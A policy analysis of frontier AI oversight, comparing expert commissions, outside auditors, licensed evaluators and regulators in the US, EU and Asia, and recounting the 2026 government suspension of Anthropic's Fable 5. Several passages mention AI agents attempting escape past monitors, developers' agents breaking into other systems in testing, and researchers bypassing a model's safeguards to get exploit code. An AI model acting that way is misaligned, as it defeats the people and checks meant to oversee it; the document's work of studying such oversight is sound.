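In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with 15 members, 12 of them chosen by members of Congress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and the other members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, and Congress put many of its recommendations into defense bills. After a privacy group sued, a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow both the freedom-of-information law and the 1972 law on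 advisory committees.

That record suggests that a commission can get its ideas enacted, but also that the industry would probably have a strong voice on it. Congress could hear developers as witnesses and appoint people with less at stake as members. Baird wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers embedded in the companies right away, without waiting for the commission's report, which weakens the objection that a commission is a way to put off a decision.

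### Five other countries

Britain relies mainly on experts inside government. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and publishes much of its research. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

No statute created the British institute or gives it a right to see a model, so it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Even so, it probably learns more about unreleased models than the EU's panel does. Ministers can change its job without Parliament's approval. In February 2025 they renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but Britain still has no frontier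 AI statute.

Of the five, only South Korea has a statute that regulates frontier models by training compute. Its AI Basic Act establishes a national AI committee, chaired by the president, that includes outside experts. The committee deals with national strategy, including investment in the industry, and doesn't review individual models.

The act also lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024. Developers of covered models must send the results of their safety measures to the ministry, so the institute sees companies' information only if the ministry passes it on or the companies cooperate.

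Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI created a headquarters made up of the prime minister and the cabinet, so no independent experts are members. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no penalties for those that don't. Japan's AI safety institute publishes guides to evaluating models and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it cannot compel developers to follow them.

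China has no single frontier AI statute. Companies must register many public-facing AI services with the government and assess their security. Experts help write technical standards. A committee of specialists that advises the science ministry published principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021.

Chinese experts have a more direct role under research ethics rules that took effect in December 2023. An institution doing certain kinds of sensitive work must get a second review from at least five outside experts. This includes work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that pose risks to safety or health. The institution's ethics committee makes the final decision, but must base it on the experts' opinion. The review happens before the work goes ahead, earlier than almost any expert review in Western frontier laws. It isn't clear how often the requirement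 applies to general-purpose models, and the public generally can't read the experts' opinions.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister set up an advisory committee and decide whether to publish its advice. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request. Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and in 2025 the government named Bengio to chair an advisory group on safe and secure AI. Neither the institute nor the advisory group has a statutory right to information from developers.

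### Scientific reports without a regulator

Two international groups assess the science for governments in general. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Bengio and grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The report makes no policy recommendations, but other advisers use it. Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, took their definition of artificial general intelligence from it.

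The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They produce an annual report that must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The panel doesn't cover military uses of AI.

Both groups can help governments agree on what the evidence shows. However, they are poorly placed to warn about a particular model before its release, because they cannot demand a developer's test results and no government has to respond to their findings.

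### The bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints the experts | Access to developers' information | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's board (vetoed) | State bill | Governor and legislature | None in the section creating it | Could block regulations and guidance |
| California's 2025 report group | Governor's request | Governor chose the three leaders | Voluntary | Shaped SB 53 |
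| California's 2026 advisers | Executive order | Governor | Voluntary | Recommendations for new laws |
| FRONTIER Act panels (proposed) | Federal bill | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Advice on evaluators' licenses |
| Baird's commission (proposed) | Would need an act of Congress | Not specified | Not specified | Advice to Congress |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | European Commission | By request through the AI Office | Alerts that the AI Office must consider |
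| UK AI Security Institute | None | Government employs them | Voluntary | Published research and advice to ministers |
| South Korea's safety institute | AI Basic Act | Government-funded institute employs them | Through the ministry or voluntary | Research and technical support |
| Japan's safety institute | None specific to it | Government agency employs them | Voluntary | Published guides |
| China's outside ethics reviewers | Government regulation | Authorities overseeing the work | Documents for the review | The institution's decision must follow from their opinion |
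| Canada's advisory group | None | Government | Voluntary | Advice to ministers |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreement among governments | Chair, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | Voluntary | Shared scientific evidence |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly, on the secretary-general's recommendation | Voluntary | Annual report |

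## Outside evaluators and auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) as well. An auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require, while an IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough. California has passed laws about both auditors and IVOs, but it doesn't require developers to hire either.

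### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

In the earlier example, a model scored 55 percent on a set of pathogen questions, just under its developer's own limit for release. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and followed its own rule. An IVO could object that the questions don't measure the practical help a terrorist would need, and tell the company to run a better test.

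Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor reviews the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the whole act, according to Skadden. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. In the audit report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied" and, if it hasn't, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

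The word "substantially" gives the auditor considerable discretion. If a company ran 39 of the 40 tests it had promised, the auditor might find substantial compliance without mentioning the missing test, even if it was the most important one. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, which would apply to all large frontier developers, is better on this point because the auditor would have to describe any material deviation. Auditors may also have little to examine in the first Illinois audits, since the duties to have a framework and an audit start on the same day.

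Even a narrow audit would help with disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders could argue only from OpenAI's published documents. An auditor with access to internal records could have established which safeguards the company applied, but could not have made the framework's wording clearer.

| Scheme | What the outsider checks | Must developers hire one? | Who approves the outsider |
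|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act | Yes, large developers | Nobody; the developer picks a competent auditor |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Compliance with the framework | Yes, large developers | Nobody; the developer picks a competent auditor |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Adequacy of safety measures | Yes, very large developers | Under secretary of commerce, by license |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system or model | No | Government Operations Agency, by designation |
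| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | Auditor must register with the same agency |

### California's voluntary system

Using a designated evaluator under SB 813 is voluntary. The enacted text doesn't require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI model in California. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also called the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

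The statute gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for designating IVOs, though Newsom's September order moved up deadlines. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider each applicant's technical expertise, its independence from the companies it assesses and how it handles conflicts of interest. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO over problems such as misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

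Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The report doesn't have to include anything about the models the IVO assessed.

An earlier version of the bill, as described by the California State Assembly, would have let an IVO assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". Legislators removed the state standards in August. California will therefore designate organizations to judge how risky a model is, but will not define how much risk is acceptable. Two IVOs could apply different standards to the same model, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

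Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California from January 1, 2029 without registering with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to have one, but those that choose to will need a registered auditor, who doesn't have to be an IVO.

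The registry will let the public report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on that client's audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned taking such a job for 12 months afterward. Without that ban, an auditor could give a client a favorable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

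Some companies fear that voluntary audits will become unavoidable in practice. SB 813 makes an audit performed under an "identified" standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that this would push companies to buy audits defensively. It also complained that the bill doesn't specify who identifies a standard, or how.

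The pressure is fairly mild, because the law also rules out liability based solely on failing to follow a standard. A developer that let a competent outsider examine its safeguards deserves some credit in court. BSA wanted the law to add that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence, which would have been a sensible clarification.

BSA's point about competence is stronger, because the law sets no minimum experience for an IVO and doesn't require accreditation or independent validation of the IVO's methods. The agency can still put these requirements in its criteria. BSA also thought California should wait until AI auditing matures, but that is less convincing now that Illinois has mandated audits from 2028, whether or not the field is mature by then.

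California's system may not stay voluntary for long. The four advisers Newsom convened in the fall have already recommended mandatory independent testing.

### The FRONTIER Act's six-month cycle

The U.S. House bill would have the under secretary of commerce license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan covering its test methods, how it would recommend fixes and check that developers made them, and how it would keep up with new technology. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the staff's qualifications. The under secretary, who could take advice from an expert panel, would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate before granting a license.

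This system would take a long time to start. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by August 28. If the first IVO with room for a client got its license on February 1, 2028, the very large developers would have until February 1, 2029, to hire one. The first report might not arrive until August 2029, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If no organization ever qualified for a license, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

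Once hired, the IVO could ask for any unredacted records, systems and staff interviews it reasonably needs, including for models the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access. A company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

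The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. Suppose it finds that a company's monitoring system misses half of the simulated escape attempts by AI agents that the company uses internally. It recommends building a better monitor and keeping the agents off the internet until the monitor works. The schedule would then run as follows:

- March 1, 2029: the IVO sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time.
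- March 15: the company must tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do. It agrees to build a better monitor but refuses to take the agents offline.
- March 22: the IVO must give its signed opinion on the company's plan, which it considers inadequate.
- March 31: the company must file a response with the under secretary that includes this opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

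Sending the report to the company and the regulator at the same time is a good rule, because the company can't ask for softer wording before the regulator sees it. The weakness is that the agents can stay online on April 1. The bill penalizes companies for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it or file on time, but not for rejecting its advice.

The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill the gap. But the penalty clause lists particular subsections of the act and doesn't mention violations of these rules. The public would also get an incomplete account, because the company must publish the original report but not the IVO's later opinion that its plan was inadequate. Congress could fix both problems by adding a penalty for breaking the corrective-action rules and making the company publish the opinion.

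If an IVO concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report, rather than having to wait six months. The company would then have seven days to reply, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. The company would have to file both with the under secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

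The supplemental report would have to assess whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophic risk. If the IVO determined that inadequate safeguards posed such a risk, it would also have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, so that the secretary could consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO reached that conclusion, so an IVO that first spent two weeks checking a worrying test result would still meet the deadline, although the bill would also require it to act as soon as practicable.

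### Losing a license

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, if it strayed so far from the plan that it couldn't do its job, or if it lost its independence from the industry. An IVO could also lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. This last ground is unusual, but it is useful because a test that worked in 2028 might no longer work by 2030, even if no one had done anything wrong.

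Approving a model that turns out to have inadequate safeguards is another ground for revocation, unless the IVO recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception gives evaluators a reason to report every weakness they find. It could also encourage them to recommend many minor fixes to protect themselves from later blame, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

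Revoking a license may be difficult if there are few IVOs. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal, leaving four big firms to audit most large companies. Three years later, US prosecutors chose not to take KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared leaving only three. An under secretary with only three licensed IVOs might also hesitate to revoke a license, because doing so could leave several developers without an evaluator.

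### Near-immunity from lawsuits

If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, the victims couldn't sue the IVO under federal or state law unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. A company whose data center burned down, for example, could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had committed willful misconduct.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification, and despite an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that carelessly skipped half of its tests would probably not be liable. The victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and couldn't demand internal documents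 until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

Some protection from liability is justified because a nonprofit with 50 employees can't pay for a $5 billion disaster, and no insurer is likely to cover it for that amount. Without immunity, qualified organizations might refuse the work or write reports too cautious to be informative.

But the bill gives IVOs more immunity from lawsuits than it needs to. It bars an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, yet its fines apply only to developers. An IVO's main punishment for lying would be losing its license, though the general federal law against false statements to the government could also apply. Fathom praises the bill's approach for making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with nearly complete immunity. Congress could instead let victims sue for gross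 negligence and cap the damages at, say, ten times the annual fee the developer pays the IVO.

### When the developer pays

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the developer would choose its outside evaluator. California's SB 813 lets an independent verification organization accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. It proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding.

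SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's audit rules both ban fees that depend on the result. That stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year. If an evaluator earns $8 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years, a harsh report could cost it $80 million, even if nobody at the developer makes a threat.

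A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this problem can be serious and that regulators can reduce it. Gujarat required plants in polluting industries to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. The state's pollution regulator certified the auditors and limited how many consecutive years an auditor could work for the same plant. Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

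The researchers studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half for the new system. In that group, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants violated the limit on particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but independent readings showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill. Plants in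 the new system also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

Gujarat's dishonest auditors were already certified, which is strong evidence against relying on certification alone. It is less clear which part of the remedy AI regulators should copy, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects.

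The lesson applies best to compliance audits and repeatable capability tests. If an auditor reports that a model broke into 3 of 20 simulated networks, a government team can run the test again. The FRONTIER Act already lets the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a finding. But a second review can't prove that an IVO was wrong to call a company's safeguards adequate, which would also make it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy.

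A regulator can learn a lot about an auditor from dozens of factory visits, but there are far fewer AI companies, and an IVO might assess only two developers. It could also take months to learn how a developer's systems work, so assigning a new IVO every year would waste much of that knowledge. Assignments of three or four years would be more practical.

The plants also had reason to clean up because Gujarat's regulator could order a badly polluting plant to close. Honest reports about AI models would have less effect if developers could ignore them, as the FRONTIER Act's current wording may allow.

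### Registration, licensing and assignment

Anthropic has proposed a less strict system than the FRONTIER Act's. In a draft bill that Politico published in October 2026, evaluators would register with the government but wouldn't need a license. The regulator would know who was assessing frontier models but wouldn't have approved their methods beforehand. A developer could therefore hire an organization that the under secretary could refuse to license under the FRONTIER Act, such as one that measured biological risk only with multiple-choice questions.

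Registration would at least be quick. It could avoid much of the two-year wait in the FRONTIER Act example, and a small team of specialists could start work without writing a plan for a whole licensing process. Congress could also use both approaches in sequence, letting registered evaluators begin immediately and requiring a license after two years.

Representative Trahan is moving in the opposite direction from Anthropic. Her revised FRONTIER Act would guarantee evaluators access and have the government assign them to developers. She released a summary of the revision on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

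Assigning evaluators to developers is the bigger change, because the July bill already gives IVOs a broad right to information. Assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator or dropping a strict one, much as the Gujarat experiment did. It would work better if evaluators were paid from a central pool. The July bill lets the under secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend those fees to pay for assessments. A developer that meets the $10 billion spending threshold for the top tier could pay 0.1 percent of that amount, or $10 million, into the pool over three years.

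If the government assigns evaluators, an administration could punish a company by giving it the harshest one, or help a friendly company by giving it the mildest. Choosing at random among the licensed IVOs that have no conflict of interest would mostly prevent this. But if there were only two or three IVOs to choose from, officials could still influence the result by deciding which ones had a conflict.

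### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies without any law requiring it. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

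A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organizations at OpenAI | IVO under the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
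|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Whatever is reasonably necessary |
| Publication | Company has no veto | Independent, but the company can request delays | Redacted report within 30 days |
| Redactions | Narrow ones the company requires | Confidential information | For listed reasons; officials can challenge them |
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law, with fines for refusing access |

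Someone with employee-like access who works beside a safety team for months could see things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as which warnings managers ignore and which tests the team drops when a launch is late. These arrangements are also already in place, while no IVO is likely to begin work under a federal law before 2028.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. An examiner works for the government, and a bank can't dismiss one for finding something embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably end or narrow their arrangements when the agreements expire. Redactions are also harder to check in a voluntary assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could read the full report and decide whether a redaction was justified, but readers of a voluntary assessment have to trust the evaluator to object if the company removes too much.

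METR works inside both companies, so it can compare how two competitors handle the same danger. But if METR overlooks a type of danger, both companies' assessments will have the same gap. This resembles the common-cause failures that Rasmussen's reactor study handled poorly. OpenAI is partly protected because it uses four organizations.

Outside evaluators can also depend on AI developers to cover the cost of computing. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished on Senator McNerney's website. METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

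Free credits are a reasonable way to support an urgent investigation, and they don't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. But an investigator who needs another $100,000 of computing to pursue an awkward finding shouldn't have to ask the company under investigation. The model used for the analysis might also misread the behavior of closely related models or share their blind spots, so investigators could repeat some of the work with another company's model. The $10 million contribution suggested above would cover 25 computing bills of this size, about $400,000 each.

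These ties could also complicate licensing, because the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to show its independence from the AI industry. The organizations with the most experience of frontier models got much of it through voluntary access from developers, so a strict reading of the requirement could exclude the best candidates. The under secretary would do better to limit the money and gifts an IVO can accept than to penalize it for having worked closely with developers.

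### Private evaluators or government testers

Supporters of licensed private evaluators argue that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Capitol Releases, says independent verification organizations (IVOs) would let oversight evolve as quickly as the technology. Fathom wants competing organizations to keep improving their methods, and the government to revoke the licenses of those whose work fails in practice.

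Private organizations can also pay more than a government agency and hire faster. If three of them test similar models in different ways, the regulator can compare the results and learn which methods find the most problems. A new administration can't reassign their staff as it could civil servants, although it could still pressure the organizations through their licenses.

Competition among evaluators won't necessarily produce better tests, because the developer is the customer and might prefer a fast, cheap evaluator that rarely finds problems. A weak test for bioweapons risk could go unnoticed for years because attacks are so rare. The regulator would therefore have to look for weak evaluators by repeating their tests and studying near misses.

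Government testers don't have this conflict, since no developer can fire them. They can also use classified knowledge. Weapons scientists may know which step in building a device is the hardest, but they can't put that step in a private company's test unless its staff have security clearances. Government testers can keep their test questions secret from developers and report an alarming result directly to someone with the power to act. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit people capable of testing frontier models.

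Government testing also depends on ministers. If they cut its budget, change its priorities or suppress a report, nobody else may be doing the work. Outside evaluation of any kind is also technically difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise, but that it remains very hard to build a test that measures what the tester intends.

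It makes sense for government staff to run the tests that need classified information and to repeat a random sample of the private evaluators' work. The Gujarat engineers checked only a fraction of the readings, but auditors never knew which ones. In the same way, a fairly small government team could keep a much larger group of private evaluators honest, at least on findings the team can reproduce.

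### Too few evaluators

A shortage of qualified evaluators could protect established developers from competition. A company that crossed the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold would have 90 days to hire an IVO. If every IVO was fully booked until 100 days after that deadline, the company could face a penalty of up to $100 million. The bill delays the duty until the first IVO with spare capacity has a license, but it has no similar exception for later shortages. A court would probably be lenient with a company that had tried to hire an IVO, but investors might not want to rely on that.

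This company would hardly be a startup, since it would have taken in more than $5 billion in three years. The burden would be heavier for developers just large enough to need a compliance audit. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $600 million in revenue about 0.8 percent of that revenue, but would cost a company with $50 billion only 0.01 percent. Established developers could also hire most of the available experts on long contracts, whether or not they meant to exclude anyone.

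These are good reasons to increase the supply of evaluators, but they don't justify exempting a new company whose model is as dangerous as its competitors'. Allowing IVOs to subcontract specialist work, as the FRONTIER Act does, would help small teams of virologists or security researchers enter the market. Congress could also suspend the hiring deadline when no IVO can take on more work, and have government staff assess the model in the meantime.

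The FRONTIER Act would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the first report would be due by March 1, 2028, only a month after the first license in the earlier example and almost a year before the first developers had to hire an IVO. By then, the report would be able to show whether anyone was applying for a license.

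## Regulators and their power to stop a model

The three American state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, let officials collect reports and seek penalties but not suspend a dangerous model. The European Commission can demand that a developer take a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act would let the US secretary of commerce halt a model's development as well as its sale. In June 2026, without such a law, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models offline.

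### The offices that receive warnings

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including engineers, lawyers and economists, and the EU budget pays for it. The Commission appoints the office's director and writes the detailed rules it applies. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some distance from politics. But the office must also promote AI in Europe, so an American developer could accuse it of going easy on European competitors.

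In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The governor appoints its director, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. SB 53 gives the office no AI specialists or income of its own. The office also lacks broad power to write rules, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a guide by the law firm DWT. The officials who read the reports can't penalize anyone, because only the attorney general, whom voters elect, can sue.

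Illinois similarly divides the work between an emergency management agency, whose director the governor appoints, and an elected attorney general. From 2028, its officials will at least have access to outside audits.

New York has the best-equipped state regulator. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, its new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, reports to a superintendent appointed by the governor, and can adopt rules "as needed". DWT points out that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade.

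Large developers must pay the office's running costs. A budget of $10 million a year would cover about 40 specialists at $250,000 each. If eight developers shared that cost equally, each would pay $1.25 million, a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, which is not a license that the office could revoke. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

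The FRONTIER Act creates its regulator, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, in one line of its definitions. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need. The under secretary could write binding rules after public comment, but three sets of rules and a system for receiving reports would be due within 180 days.

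The FRONTIER Act authorizes no budget for this work and no special salaries. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them. The June discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing testing center, and allowed it to pay experts above the normal federal scale. The bill drops both provisions and doesn't mention the center.

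CAISI's recent history shows why appointments matter. It had completed more than 40 model assessments by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But no statute protects it, and one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares to take the post.

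An under secretary whom the secretary alone could hire and dismiss would be in a similarly weak position. Senate confirmation wouldn't prevent dismissal, but it would let senators question the nominee in public about ties to developers and the White House.

| Regulator | Who chooses its head | Funding | Power to write rules | Strongest measure against a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Commission writes them | Commission can demand its withdrawal from sale |
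| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor, with Senate confirmation | General state and federal funds | Mainly reporting procedures | None; attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York office | Superintendent, whom the governor appoints, oversees it | Large developers | Broad | None; department can seek penalties |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Governor, with Senate confirmation | General state and federal funds | Mainly reporting procedures | None; attorney general can seek penalties |
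| FRONTIER Act under secretary | Secretary of commerce | No budget in the bill; fees for registration | Broad | Secretary can suspend development, use or sale |

### From a warning to a market ban in Europe

The AI Office usually starts by demanding documents and answers from the developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, the office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, but it doesn't have to consult the scientific panel unless a qualified alert started the case.

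If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can demand safeguards. It can also tell the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw the model or recall it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can skip this step when the matter is urgent.

The AI Office may instead open what the AI Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end this way, because it spares both sides a long argument over how dangerous the model is.

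The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives false or incomplete answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a demand to restrict a model. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must give the developer a chance to respond to its preliminary findings, and the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

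These powers work best against a product on sale. The Commission can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a sales ban doesn't affect a model that only its developer uses.

The Commission reportedly plans to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which would test this weakness. The companies' agents broke into other systems during testing, so stopping sales would be a poor remedy even if the Commission proved that the AI Act applied. Binding commitments on how the companies contain their models would be more useful because they could also cover later models. A fine might still be appropriate if either company had been careless or gave misleading answers to a formal request.

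### How the government took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

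The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, a letter telling one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department can send such letters without first writing a general rule. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for this one in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

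- a 2018 statute that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

Both grounds required a new reading of the law. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, although a rule from January 2025 had covered model weights. It also treated remote access as an export, even though Anthropic's weights stayed on computers belonging to the company or its cloud providers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't have that power.

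An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The 2018 statute exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger has few other arguments.

The factual basis is also in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to several other models, and all of them completed it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

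Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic denied that the government had raised this with it. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but thought the public record gave some support to the fear of foreign military use.

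On June 26, Lutnick let a list of American organizations use Mythos again. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could choose who used it. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

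Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The promises are legally voluntary, but the company made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its best product.

The government's best defense is that it had to decide quickly. Three days after launch, it had evidence of a flaw in the safeguards of a model that was exceptionally capable at hacking, and it couldn't yet know how serious the flaw was. A short pause may be reasonable in that position, but the 18 days that followed are harder to justify. A few specialists could probably have repeated the test on other public models within a day or two, which would have shown whether Fable added any danger. The export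 control procedure didn't require anyone to do so.

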